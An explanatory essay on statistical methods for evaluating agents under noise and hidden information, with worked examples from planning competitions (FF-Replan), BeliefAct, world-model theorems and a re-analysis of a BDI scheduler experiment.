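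Pass@k is relevant only if someone can recognize a success and the agent can try again. A robot that has dropped a vase can't try again, so pass^k is more useful for tasks with dead ends. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency as the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's observed success rate on a task. A task that the agent always fails gets a perfect score, so this measure has to be reported with the success rate. It also overestimates consistency when there are few runs. An agent with an even chance of success on each task should score 0, but with five runs per task it scores 0.2 on average.

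In a noise sweep, repeated runs can differ because the noise differed or because the agent behaved differently under the same noise. Running the agent several times on each of several noise sequences separates these two causes. Language-model agents should be run repeatedly even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness from their choice of words. In one pair of runs at that setting, Bjarnason and colleagues saw the model's reasoning diverge at the 94th token (a word or part of a word), and only one run solved the task. They ran each of 12 setups ten times on 500 programming tasks, and the gap between a setup's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

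*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that reporting the best run makes the problem worse. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical in Bjarnason and colleagues' data, the best of five identical runs will be about 1.7 points above the true average.

### Pairing the runs

Every noise level should use the same tasks and, where possible, the same random seeds (the numbers that determine a simulator's random events). Then differences between levels can't come from one level having easier tasks.

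Pairing works best when the paired runs have noise that is as similar as possible. For each sound in the two-door task, the simulator can draw one random number between 0 and 1, use it at every noise level, and make the sound wrong if the number is below the error rate. Any sound that is wrong at 5% noise is then also wrong at 15%. For an agent that acts on one sound, the result changes between the two levels in 10% of runs, and the variance of the paired difference is 0.10 − 0.10² = 0.09. With separate random numbers, the variance would be 0.0475 + 0.1275 = 0.175, so the experimenter would need almost twice as many runs for the same precision.

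The simulator should use separate random number sequences for the world, the noise and the agent. If they share one, a single extra sound can shift every later event, and the runs are no longer comparable.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula for the variance of a difference between two scores on the same task:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The covariance is positive when agents tend to do poorly on the same tasks. Analyzing the differences between agents on each task then makes the comparison more precise. Miller calls this gain in precision "free" because it requires no extra runs. The experimenter only has to keep each agent's result for each task.

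### Many runs on few tasks

Ten runs on each of 30 mazes are not equivalent to one run on each of 300. How much this matters depends on what the result is meant to describe. *New Report*, which announces the 2026 guidance on evaluation statistics from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions.

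Suppose the agent's chance of solving a maze is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across all possible mazes. The table gives the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of the agent's success rate for the two designs.

| Design | Success on these mazes | Success on similar mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 mazes, one run each | 2.4 points | 2.9 points |
| 30 mazes, ten runs each | 2.4 points | 5.8 points |

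The two designs measure performance on their own mazes with equal precision, but the 300-maze design is twice as precise for mazes in general. Treating the ten runs on each of 30 mazes as 300 independent runs gives an error of 2.9 points, which is wrong both for those 30 mazes and for mazes in general.

The usual correction is a clustered standard error, which accounts for the similarity of results within each task. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that it was three times as large as the ordinary standard error. For the spread of difficulty above, he calculates that a second run per task reduces the variance by a third, but that even unlimited runs would reduce it by only two thirds. After a few runs per task, adding tasks is usually a better use of the budget.

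For learned agents, the cluster may be a whole training run. A thousand tests of one trained network give a precise result for that network but little information about the training method, which might produce a much worse network next time. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), which studies methods that improve an agent automatically, found that scores from independent runs often formed several separate groups because the resulting agents differed in quality.

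### Intervals and sample sizes

A success rate needs a confidence interval, but the common formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), works badly near 0 and 100%. Chattopadhayay and Halder obtained 38 successes in 40 runs with exact beliefs in the prompt, for which the formula gives an interval of 88% to 102%. The Wilson interval, which always stays between 0 and 100%, gives 83% to 99%.

To compare two agents, the experimenter should calculate an interval for the difference between their success rates. Bryson, Lowe and Stein, in *Hypothesis Testing for Complex Agents*, an early guide to experiments with robots and virtual characters, conclude that a difference is unreliable when the two agents' intervals overlap. That rule is too strict. If two agents succeed in 190 and 176 of 200 independent runs each, their Wilson intervals are 91–97% and 83–92%, which overlap. But the interval for the 7-point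 difference runs from about 1.6 to 12.4 points, which excludes zero, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

To plan a study, the experimenter chooses the smallest difference worth detecting, δ, and the power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For independent runs, a formula from Miller reduces to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ δ².

Here n is the number of runs per condition, and the constants correspond to a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power. Success rates of 95% and 90% have variances of 0.0475 and 0.09, so distinguishing them takes n = 7.85 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 430. Distinguishing 95% from 85% takes about 140 runs per condition, and distinguishing 95% from 94% takes more than 8,000.

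Pairing the runs by task changes the 430 by an amount that depends on how often the agent fails the same task at both noise levels. If every task it fails at the lower level is also one it fails at the higher level, about 150 pairs are enough. If it never fails the same task at both levels, about 460 are needed. A pilot can show which case is closer.

When each run covers a whole set of tasks, the number of runs needed depends on how much the total score varies between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that detecting a model upgrade on its coding task would take about 21 runs of each version, and telling different coding agents apart would take 39 to 113 runs of each. In *The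 Resolution Hypothesis*, detecting a gap of 1.2 points would take 33 to 181 independent runs per method, depending on the benchmark. A quarter of the margins in the nine papers it surveyed were 1.2 points or less.

A perfect score also has a confidence interval. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% would still get through 300 independent runs without a failure about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. After 300 runs without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. In general, the limit after n runs without a failure is about 3 ÷ n, so ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 such runs. The calculation assumes independent runs, so it doesn't apply to ten runs on each of 30 tasks, where an agent that passes a task once will probably pass it again.

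Official guidance now includes several of these practices. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written for a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends power analysis, several trials per test item and reporting uncertainty. It excludes tests of agents from its scope but notes that many of its practices apply to them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft that covers agent systems but describes its practices as preliminary.

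### Comparing several agents at several noise levels

Four agents form six pairs, so comparing every pair at six noise levels takes 36 tests. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 84%. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Distinguishing 95% from 90% would then take about 900 runs per condition instead of 430. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict because it limits the expected share of false positives among the reported differences.

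It is often better to fit one model to all the runs. Bryson and colleagues recommend logistic regression when each run ends in success or failure. For two agents, the model could be

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × noise + β₂ × agent + β₃ × noise × agent + u,

where p is the chance of success, "agent" is 0 for one agent and 1 for the other, and u allows each task to have its own difficulty. The interaction term, β₃, measures whether noise affects the two agents differently, so one test can replace a separate comparison at every level.

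*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses a model of this kind, with a separate difficulty for each prompt, to test how two settings of a language model interact. It applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to its main tests and labels the others exploratory. For larger comparisons, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends first testing whether the models differ at all.

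These mixed models combine fixed effects, such as noise, with random differences between tasks. They can also separate variation between tasks from variation between runs of the same task, as Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) show in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, guidance that NIST announced. NIST notes that the models can give more precise estimates but need more assumptions. For example, the equation above assumes that noise changes the log odds by the same amount on every task. If noise ruins some tasks and hardly affects others, the model needs a separate noise effect for each task. Otherwise, β₃ may look more certain than it is.

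The interaction term can also suggest a different conclusion about robustness than the success rates do. In the two-door task, the log odds of success equal k times the log odds that a sound is correct, where k is the lead the agent waits for. An agent that waits for a lead of three therefore has a steeper slope than one that waits for a lead of two, and would appear more sensitive to noise in the fitted model. But when accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the success rate of the agent that waits for three drops by 35 points, from almost 100% to 65%, while the other agent's drops by 40 points, to 60%. The experimenter should therefore convert the fitted model back into success rates at each noise level before deciding which agent is more robust.

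## Checking whether success came from handling uncertainty

An agent can reach its goals under noise because it accounts for uncertainty, or because mistakes in the task are so easy to correct that it doesn't need to. The goal-achievement rate alone doesn't show which. This became clear in the 2000s, when a program that ignored probabilities beat programs designed to reason about them.

### FF-Replan and the planning competitions

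The first International Probabilistic Planning Competition, in 2004, used problems in which an action could have several different effects. Each planner received the rules of a problem, including the probability of every effect, and had up to 30 attempts to reach the goal. A server sent the planner the new state after every action, so the outcomes of actions were uncertain but the current state was always known.

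Most entrants treated the problems as Markov decision processes. The winner, FF-Replan, removed the probabilities from each problem and passed the resulting deterministic version to FF, a fast conventional planner (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007, *FF-Replan*). FF-Replan followed FF's plan until an action had an unexpected effect, then replanned from the new state.

Yoon and colleagues tried two ways of removing chance. The version that won in 2004 kept only the most likely effect of each action. A later version turned every possible effect into a separate action, as if the planner could choose which one would happen. If a robot had a 1% chance of clearing a ditch when it jumped, the first version would assume it always fell in, while the second could plan on clearing it.

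Either method works well when a surprise does little harm. In many of the 2004 problems, the planner had to stack blocks, and the worst accident was dropping one on the table, where the planner could pick it up again. The results table shows the number of successes in 30 attempts for four problems that caused more trouble.

| 2004 problem | What makes it hard | Most likely effect only | All effects as actions | Best other planner |
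|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding blocks | putting down a block may destroy what is under it | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Tires | a flat tire with no spare ends the trip | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| Tower of Hanoi | moving two disks at once may lead to a dead end | 0 | 11 | 17 |
| Air travel | each step usually fails and needs repeating | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The exploding blocks, tires and Tower of Hanoi problems all have dead ends, states from which the planner can no longer reach the goal. The first version of FF-Replan left these dead ends out of its simplified problem because the effects that lead to them weren't the most likely ones. The second version included them but planned as if it could always avoid them. The air travel problem has no dead ends, but the most likely result of trying to complete a step is that nothing happens, so the first version's simplified problem had no solution.

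FF-Replan did not enter the 2006 competition, but Yoon and colleagues ran it unofficially on the same 135 problems, 15 from each of nine domains, with 30 attempts per problem. The table compares FF-Replan's share of successful attempts with that of FPG, the official winner.

| 2006 domain | Dead ends | All effects as actions | Most likely effect only | FPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | no | 86% | 77% | 63% |
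| Elevators | no | 93% | 93% | 76% |
| Random | no | 100% | 73% | 65% |
| Zeno (air travel) | no | 100% | 7% | 27% |
| Drive | yes | 71% | 0% | 56% |
| Exploding Blocksworld | yes | 52% | 52% | 43% |
| Pitchcatch | yes | 54% | 0% | 23% |
| Schedule | yes | 51% | 0% | 54% |
| Tireworld | yes | 82% | 69% | 75% |

The version with all effects succeeded in 77% of attempts on average, compared with 54% for FPG. The version that won in 2004 averaged only 41%, so the two competition results come from rather different planners.

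Surprisingly, FF-Replan came first in three of the five domains with dead ends, even though it had no way of weighing risks. Yoon and colleagues think the main reason is that it could handle larger problems than planners that calculated with probabilities. They also point out that the 2006 exploding blocks problems were much easier than the 2004 ones because the explosions mattered far less. Many Tireworld problems didn't require a careful choice of route, and FF-Replan seems to have been lucky enough not to get a flat tire on those that did. A domain can therefore contain dead ends without testing whether a planner avoids them.

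Success rates also don't show how many actions a planner wastes. In Blocksworld, FF-Replan used 73 actions per successful attempt, about twice as many as FOALP, which solved every problem there. In Pitchcatch, FF-Replan used 588 actions, compared with 20 for FPG, although FPG succeeded less than half as often and may have solved only the easier problems.

### Problems that require probabilities

Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, worked out which problems a replanner like FF-Replan can't solve as well as a planner that uses probabilities. They call such problems "probabilistically interesting". *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, an informal account of their work, gives three conditions:

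- There is more than one path from the start to the goal.
- The agent's choices, and not only luck, affect which path it takes.
- There is a dead end that the agent can make less likely by choosing a different action, while still having a chance of reaching the goal either way.

Little and Thiebaux's example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Calling for help is certain to work, since someone will put the ladder back. Climbing down without it is quicker but has a 40% chance of a fatal fall. A planner that keeps only the most likely effect assumes the climb will succeed and chooses it because it is the shorter plan. A planner that treats every effect as a separate action also looks for the shortest plan, so it makes the same choice. With either planner, the person dies in 40% of runs. Replanning doesn't help, because no plan can recover from a fatal fall.

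Another method gives each effect a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of its probability, so the plan with the lowest total penalty is the one most likely to go exactly as written. The climb then has a penalty of −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51 and calling for help has a penalty of 0, so the planner calls for help. But this method considers only one sequence of events at a time. Suppose one action can lead to the goal in ten ways, each with a probability of 9%, and another in only one way, with a probability of 50%. If every other effect is fatal, the planner chooses the second action, although the first succeeds 90% of the time.

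The same conditions can help with hidden states if we treat the agent's belief as the state. The two-door task meets all three because opening the wrong door ends the run, and listening first makes that mistake less likely.

A planner without probabilities can still succeed on a problem that meets the conditions. *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning* (Pineda and Zilberstein, 2017) discusses the triangle tireworld, a driving problem that researchers had classed as probabilistically interesting. Any move may cause a flat tire, and only one route has a spare at every stop. A planner that assumes a flat tire after every move can only reach the goal by that route, so it finds the best plan on a map of any size.

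But someone has to pick the right simplification. Pineda and Zilberstein had a program learn which one to use by testing each on small problems with the original probabilities. The planner then ignored chance, but the choice of simplification had already taken it into account. Success on this problem shows that uncertainty was handled somewhere in the design, though not necessarily during the run.

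Pineda and Zilberstein's planner can prepare in advance for up to k surprises, where k = 0 means planning for none. An experimenter could run it at k = 0, 1 and 2 on a new set of problems. If the success rate hardly changes, the problems probably don't reward planning ahead for a few surprises. They note that a larger k can occasionally lead to a worse plan, so this evidence is only suggestive.

### Memory improvability

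The planning competitions hid nothing about the present state. For tasks with hidden information, checking for memory improvability, as Tao and colleagues do, serves a similar purpose. If better-informed agents don't score higher than worse-informed ones when other factors are roughly equal, a high score can't show that an agent coped well with missing information.

For Battleship, Tao and colleagues also describe a better-informed agent that doesn't see the ships. It has "perfect memory", meaning it sees a grid of all its earlier hits and misses. An agent that learns to remember its shots should be able to perform as well.

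A task can produce a gap between the least and best informed agents without testing memory. In the two-door task with exactly two sounds, knowing where the prize is would raise the success rate, but remembering both sounds instead of one would not. The perfect-memory agent is therefore the better comparison for an experimenter who wants to know whether an agent uses its past observations well.

Tao and colleagues tested three learning methods with memory on their POBAX tasks. In each task, all three scored above an agent that used only the latest observation and below a better-informed agent. When the original task had no suitable comparison, the researchers could create one by hiding more information from the agent. For example, in Crafter, a survival game, they removed the inventory from the screen so the agent had to remember what it was carrying.

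Adding random noise to sensor readings, one of the most common ways to make a task uncertain, may not test how well an agent handles uncertainty. In noisy versions of two simple balancing tasks, agents without memory already do well. A sweep of noise levels on such a task could show high success at every level even if the agent handles uncertainty poorly.

Finding no gap can also mean that the task is too hard for other reasons. Tao and colleagues left out one maze because the reward was so hard to find that all three methods struggled. Changing how many copies of a task an agent trains on at once also made a large difference in a maze, even when total experience stayed the same. An experimenter who finds no gap should therefore try other training settings before concluding that missing information doesn't matter.

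Even a large gap doesn't show that a task requires probabilities. In T-Maze, the agent has no uncertainty left once it has seen the signal at the start. RockSample is a better test of handling uncertainty because its sensor readings can be wrong and their accuracy depends on distance, so the agent has to decide which rocks to check and from where.

### What recorded beliefs can show

In BeliefAct, the household-robot system that Li and colleagues built, a language model lists questions about hidden facts, possible answers and a probability for each answer. It also lists an action to test each answer and the observation to expect if that answer is right.

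On four of the six tasks where Li and colleagues compared the robot's probabilities with the simulator, its Brier score (lower is better) was worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. When predicting which items an unseen helper would deliver, for example, it scored 1.22, compared with 0.91 for equal probabilities. Its probabilities did improve after the first relevant observation. Across 56 episodes, the average probability of the true answer rose from 0.25 to 0.40, and the share of top answers that were right rose from 21% to 44%.

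When the probabilities were removed but the answers were kept in order, the robot was slower on tasks where things move during the episode. The average over all 240 episodes hardly changed, from 61.4 rounds with probabilities to 61.8 without. The published averages imply that the robot was faster without probabilities on the two tasks with a fixed hidden rule, taking about 70 rounds instead of 79. Confident wrong answers may have done more harm on those tasks, but part of the difference could be chance because each version ran only once per episode.

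The benefit of writing down beliefs also depended on the language model. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, BeliefAct needed 61.4 rounds on average, compared with 66.5 for a simpler agent that kept notes but no explicit beliefs. With the stronger GPT-6.1 Terra, the two needed 56.1 and 55.5 rounds. Perhaps the stronger model keeps track of hidden facts well enough without a separate record. Experimenters therefore can't assume that an agent without written beliefs has no useful ones.

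Li and colleagues found better evidence for the role of beliefs in the timing of the gains. They took 54 episodes that five different agents all completed and split each one when the agent first saw that something had moved. Before that point, all five agents took between 11 and 13 rounds. Afterward, BeliefAct took 19.8 rounds and the simpler agent took 24.7. If BeliefAct were just better at moving around the house, it should also have been faster before it saw the change. A rival that generated hypotheses for a conventional planner took 21.7 rounds after seeing the change, too close to BeliefAct's result to tell the two apart. The timing therefore supports the idea that using evidence helps more than it supports the idea that probabilities do.

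Morenville and Piette (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty*, tested the value of probabilities more directly by giving the same two game-playing programs different kinds of belief. One kind listed only the identities each hidden piece could still have; a Stratego piece that has moved, for example, can't be a bomb. The other kind added an estimated probability for each identity. The programs, one of which searched further ahead, played a small version of Stratego and the card game Goofspiel, with 1,000 matches for each pairing.

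| Comparison | Mini-Stratego | Goofspiel |
|---|---|---|
| Simple program: wins with probabilities against constraints only | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| Searching program: wins with probabilities against constraints only | 50.9% | 50.9% |
| Constraints only: wins for the searching program against the simple one | 54.9% | 78.5% |

Changing the planner made a clear difference, but adding probabilities did not. With 1,000 matches, the 95% margin of error is about three percentage points, so adding probabilities may still have a small benefit.

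However, the probabilities in this test could add little to the lists, because both were based on the same information. Each probability was an estimate of how often an identity appears among the arrangements that the rules still allow. Neither kind of belief reflected how opponents tend to play. In Stratego, moving a piece boldly toward strong enemy pieces may reveal what it is, and a belief that used such clues might have helped more. Both programs also used the beliefs only to sample ten complete arrangements before each move, and then planned as if each were true. Morenville and Piette suggest that probabilities may matter more for agents that use them directly, or in games where uncertainty lasts longer.

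### From success to an accurate inner model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that success reveals something about what an agent knows when the agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, even if good results don't require good probabilities. Their "world model" is a set of estimates of T, the probabilities with which actions change the state.

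In the proof, the agent faces a series of bets. Suppose a robot's gripper holds a cup with probability 0.7. For each bet, the agent's first action commits it to one of two goals, either at most k successes in the next 20 grasps or more than k. When k is 13, the better choice is "more than 13", which has a probability of 61%. When k is 14, the better choice is "at most 14", at 58%. An agent that always chooses well switches at 14, so the experimenter can tell from its actions alone that its choices reflect a success rate of about 14 ÷ 20 = 0.7.

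Real agents make some bad choices, so the theorem allows for a shortfall δ. The agent must achieve every goal in the set with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. If the goals can have up to n steps, and P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, then the experimenter can recover an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

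For the gripper, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. The bound is much weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. If P is 0.01, the error can be as large as 0.015, so an agent could meet the requirement while treating a one-in-a-hundred accident as impossible, which matters in tasks with rare dead ends.

The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and always makes the same choice in the same situation. The number of states is finite, the rules don't change, and the agent can get from any state to any other, so there are no dead ends. The agent also has to plan beyond its next action, because Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals for the next step without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

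FF-Replan shows why the range of goals matters. The version that treats every effect as a separate action would make the same choice between the two gripper goals whether the gripper worked 30% or 70% of the time, so it would fail the bets. Yet it outperformed every entrant in 2006. A high success rate on a fixed set of problems can therefore show that an agent's choices reflect accurate probabilities only if the problems include choices that depend on those probabilities.

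The agent may not need to pass every bet in practice. Richens and colleagues trained agents in small random worlds with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main condition. They could still recover the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents became able to achieve longer goals.

An agent can know how its actions change the world without knowing the world's current state. Richens and colleagues left open what an agent would have to know about hidden facts, and two later papers address this. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of the state, provided δ is less than one half.

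That result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. After the first action, the best policy in the proof moves at random until it has tried the relevant action often enough. This works as well as any other method because there is no time limit. The agent has to know which bet is better, but it doesn't have to work out where it is, and it can achieve a goal without knowing it. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the true state, and that it might also fail if slow success counted for less.

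*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) addresses beliefs more directly. It proves that when some information is hidden from an agent, the agent can do well on average across a suitable range of tasks only if it has a memory that works like a belief. The proof also uses bets: an agent that rarely chooses the worse bet has to distinguish between past observations that call for clearly different choices.

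Such a memory can be simple. In the two-door task, a program can add 1 for each left sound, subtract 1 for each right sound, and open a door when the total reaches 2 or −2. At q = 0.85 it succeeds 97% of the time. It needs to store the total, but it has no estimate of q and would follow the same rule at q = 0.6. Its success shows that it keeps track of the evidence, but not that it represents how reliable the evidence is.

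### Tests that separate the explanations

An experimenter can test whether an agent handles uncertainty by changing the value of information. The program above always waits for a lead of two. An agent that understands the sounds should wait for a larger lead when it learns that they have become less accurate, and a smaller one when the penalty for each sound increases. The experimenter can also offer a second source of sounds that carries no information. If the agent consults it as often as the useful one, its listening does not depend on whether the sounds are informative. These tests measure what the agent does before it opens a door, so they can distinguish between agents with equal success rates.

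Making errors irreversible tests whether the agent waits when it should. The best design runs the same task with and without the chance to correct a mistake. In the two-door task at q = 0.85, an agent that opens a door at random and one that waits for a lead of two both succeed every time if they can try again. If the run ends after the agent opens one door, the random agent succeeds 50% of the time and the waiting agent 97%.

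BeliefAct shows that an irreversible action can reveal when an agent fails to act on its own uncertainty. Li and colleagues explain that most mistakes in their tasks can be undone within the limit of 200 rounds, and the five agents' success rates ranged only from 82.5% to 86.7%. In one task, however, the robot had to store items in places that might lose them, then declare that it had finished. It declared this too early in 10 of 30 episodes. In nine of those, its recorded beliefs gave no storage place a probability above 0.5 of being the one that loses items, but nothing in the system made it wait until it was more certain.

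In five of the ten failures, the robot had also lowered the probability it gave to the place that was really losing items, because it had watched the items there and seen none disappear. But items disappeared only when the robot wasn't looking. In those five failures, the robot therefore both misread the evidence and stopped while it still had doubts. The success rate alone would not have revealed either fault.

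A baseline that ignores uncertainty is worth running on every problem before the main experiment. Yoon and colleagues suggest using a replanner to help design problems on which replanners do badly, but this could make a comparison unfair if the same replanner then appears in the results. The experimenter should choose the problems with one set of runs, measure the agents with another, and also report results on the full set of problems. Otherwise some problems will look hard for the replanner only because it was unlucky in the first runs. Li and colleagues used simulations to check that each of their tasks with moving objects required beliefs. The agent had to be able to infer the hidden rule from what it saw, and acting on different assumptions about that rule had to lead to different costs or success rates.

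The most direct test is to change the agent's belief without changing the world. Suppose the prize is on the left and the agent has heard two left sounds. The experimenter replaces the number the agent receives as its belief with a different one and records its next action. The table shows what three agents would do. All three open the correct door when the belief is accurate, so we can't distinguish them by their success rates.

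| Belief in "left" that the agent receives | Waits until it is 95% sure | Treats its most likely belief as certain | Ignores the number and counts the sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | opens left | opens left | opens left |
| 0.60 | listens | opens left | opens left |
| 0.40 | listens | opens right | opens left |
| 0.03 | opens right | opens right | opens left |

The middle rows are the most useful because only an intermediate belief shows whether the agent takes account of how sure it is. Reversing the belief shows only whether the agent uses it at all. It also helps to move the prize while keeping the belief and the sounds the same. The agent's choice shouldn't change. If it does, the agent is getting information about the prize some other way, perhaps through a fault in the simulator.

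For language-model agents, shuffling the probabilities among the possible answers is a better test than removing them. Removing them also changes the prompt's length and layout, which may affect the model for unrelated reasons. Shuffling keeps the layout and breaks only the link between each answer and its probability. If an agent does just as well with the probabilities shuffled, it probably isn't using them.

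A trained network may have no explicit belief to replace. Richens and colleagues describe how researchers look for one inside the network, change it, and check whether the network then acts as if the world had changed. They warn that when this test is used to prove that a network has a world model, it may assume that the network has one. A simpler method is to replace the network's entire memory with a copy from another run, which doesn't require finding the belief. Suppose the agent has heard two sounds from the left and receives the memory from a run with two sounds from the right. If it then opens the door on the right, that memory contains the information it acts on. To find out whether the memory also records how sure the agent is, the experimenter can copy it from a run with one sound from each side and see whether the agent goes back to listening.

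## A published experiment examined step by step

The 2020 study by Yao and colleagues appears to show that an agent can achieve many of its goals when most of its beliefs are wrong. Even at the highest error level, their agent achieved slightly more goals than a simpler agent with perfect information. How much credit their agent deserves depends on how the experiment produced the errors, how the simpler agent worked and the consequences of a mistake.

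### Belief-desire-intention agents and goal-plan trees

The agent in the study is a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. It has beliefs about the world, goals (its desires) and a library of plans, which programmers usually write. When it commits to a plan for a goal, that plan becomes an intention. Most such agents treat a belief as either true or false, as Archibald, Sevegnani and Xu note in *Modelling and verifying BDI agents under uncertainty* (2025). Yao and colleagues wanted to allow for doubt. In their example, an automated taxi may be only 75% sure, from experience, that passengers are waiting at a taxi rank.

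A goal-plan tree shows all the ways to achieve one goal. As Logan, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2017) explain in *Progressing Intention Progression*, each goal has alternative plans, any one of which is enough, and each plan has steps that the agent must all complete. A step is either an action or a smaller goal with plans of its own. Yao and Logan (2016), in *Action-Level Intention Selection for BDI Agents*, give the example of an elevator whose plan for delivering passengers is to go to their floor, let them board, go to their destination and let them out. Going to a floor is a smaller goal with two plans, one for when the elevator is already there and one for when it has to move.

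An agent with several goals has to keep choosing which tree to work on next, and one plan can spoil another. Yao and Logan describe a Mars rover that has to analyze a rock and transmit a picture. Analyzing the rock overwrites the memory that holds the picture, and transmitting the picture moves the rover out of position for collecting the rock. The rover can therefore do both only if it collects the rock and compresses the picture before it analyzes or transmits anything.

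The experiment compared four ways of choosing the next step. First-in-first-out (FIFO) works on one intention until that intention succeeds or gets stuck, then starts the next. Round-robin takes one step of each intention in turn. SA, Yao and Logan's scheduler, simulates many possible orders before each step but treats the agent's beliefs as true. SAU, the new scheduler, extends SA to uncertain beliefs.

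### How SAU chooses a step

Before each step, SAU builds a tree of possible futures. Each branch is an attempt at the next action of one intention, and it leads to two states, one in which the action works and one in which it fails. An action works if all its preconditions hold, so SAU multiplies its degrees of belief in them to get the chance of success, Pₜ. If it believes each of two preconditions at 0.8, Pₜ is 0.64. SAU then plays out ten random continuations from each state and counts the goals achieved. It explores the branch with the highest value of

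νₜPₜ + ν_f P_f + C √(ln κₚ ÷ (κₜ + κ_f)).

Here νₜ and ν_f are the average numbers of goals after success and failure, and P_f is 1 − Pₜ. If the continuations average 8 goals after success and 7 after failure, the first two terms add up to 7.64. The last term favors branches that SAU has rarely visited. The κ terms count visits to the parent state and to the branch's two states, and the constant C sets how much SAU explores. After 100 rounds, SAU attempts the action it has explored most.

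If the action fails, SAU drops the current plan and returns to the plan's goal, where it can choose again. It also halves its belief in each of the action's two preconditions. If the action succeeds, SAU becomes certain that the preconditions held and that the intended effects are now true.

The halving rule is a rough substitute for Bayes' rule. Suppose the agent is correctly certain of one precondition and assigns the other a probability of 0.6. A failure then proves that the second is false. The halving rule, as Yao and colleagues describe it, would instead cut the two probabilities to 0.5 and 0.3, so the agent would no longer be certain of the true precondition. Some of the lost goals may therefore result from poor belief updating rather than from the scheduler.

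### The experiment and its results

Yao and colleagues generated 50 sets of ten random trees. Each tree was five levels deep, with two plans for every goal, three actions in every plan and two preconditions for every action. Achieving one top-level goal therefore took 15 successful actions. The world consisted of 60 true-or-false facts, and each tree used 30 of them, so the plans often interfered with each other. Only the agent's actions changed these facts in the static world, while in the changing world about one fact also changed on its own every two steps.

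All four schedulers first ran with perfect information. The table shows the average number of goals achieved out of ten.

| Scheduler, with true beliefs | Static world | Changing world |
|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| FIFO | 6.16 | 4.94 |
| SA | 9.58 | 7.98 |
| SAU | 9.58 | 7.98 |

SAU matched SA exactly, as it should, because its formula reduces to the ordinary one when the agent is certain of everything.

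The experimenters then ran the noise sweep on SAU only. They drew an error for each of its beliefs from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2, and raised the mean from 0 to 0.7. The second column below, calculated from that distribution, gives the share of beliefs with an error above 0.5, where the agent leans toward the wrong answer.

| Mean error | Beliefs that lean the wrong way | SAU, static world | SAU, changing world |
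|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9.30 | 7.52 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 9.08 | 7.22 |
| 0.2 | 7% | 8.66 | 6.96 |
| 0.3 | 16% | 8.24 | 6.66 |
| 0.4 | 31% | 7.74 | 6.38 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 7.30 | 5.94 |
| 0.6 | 69% | 6.78 | 5.50 |
| 0.7 | 84% | 6.46 | 5.10 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that performance "degrades gracefully" and that SAU still outperforms FIFO and round-robin when the error is large. The averages do fall steadily in both worlds.

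### What the error levels mean

Beliefs could be wrong even when the mean error was set to 0. Half the draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 are negative, but an error can't be less than 0, and the paper doesn't explain how the program handled those draws. If the program replaced them with 0, the true average error at this level was about 0.08. If it drew again until the value was possible, the average was about 0.16. At the next level, the averages would be 0.14 and 0.20 respectively, so the first step in the sweep was only about half as large as labelled.

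The 0.5 level is the most revealing. There, the agent's degree of belief in a statement averages 0.5, with the same spread, whether the statement is true or false, so these beliefs carry no information about the world. This level comes close to a no-information baseline with every belief set to 0.5, which the study does not include.

With these useless starting beliefs, SAU still achieved 7.30 goals in the static world, 76% of its score with perfect information and more than FIFO achieved with true beliefs. Most of SAU's score therefore didn't depend on its starting beliefs. Accurate beliefs added 2.28 goals, bringing the score to 9.58. At a mean error of 0.3, SAU scored 8.24, only 0.94 more than with useless beliefs. It had lost 59% of the benefit of accurate beliefs, although its total score had fallen by only 14%.

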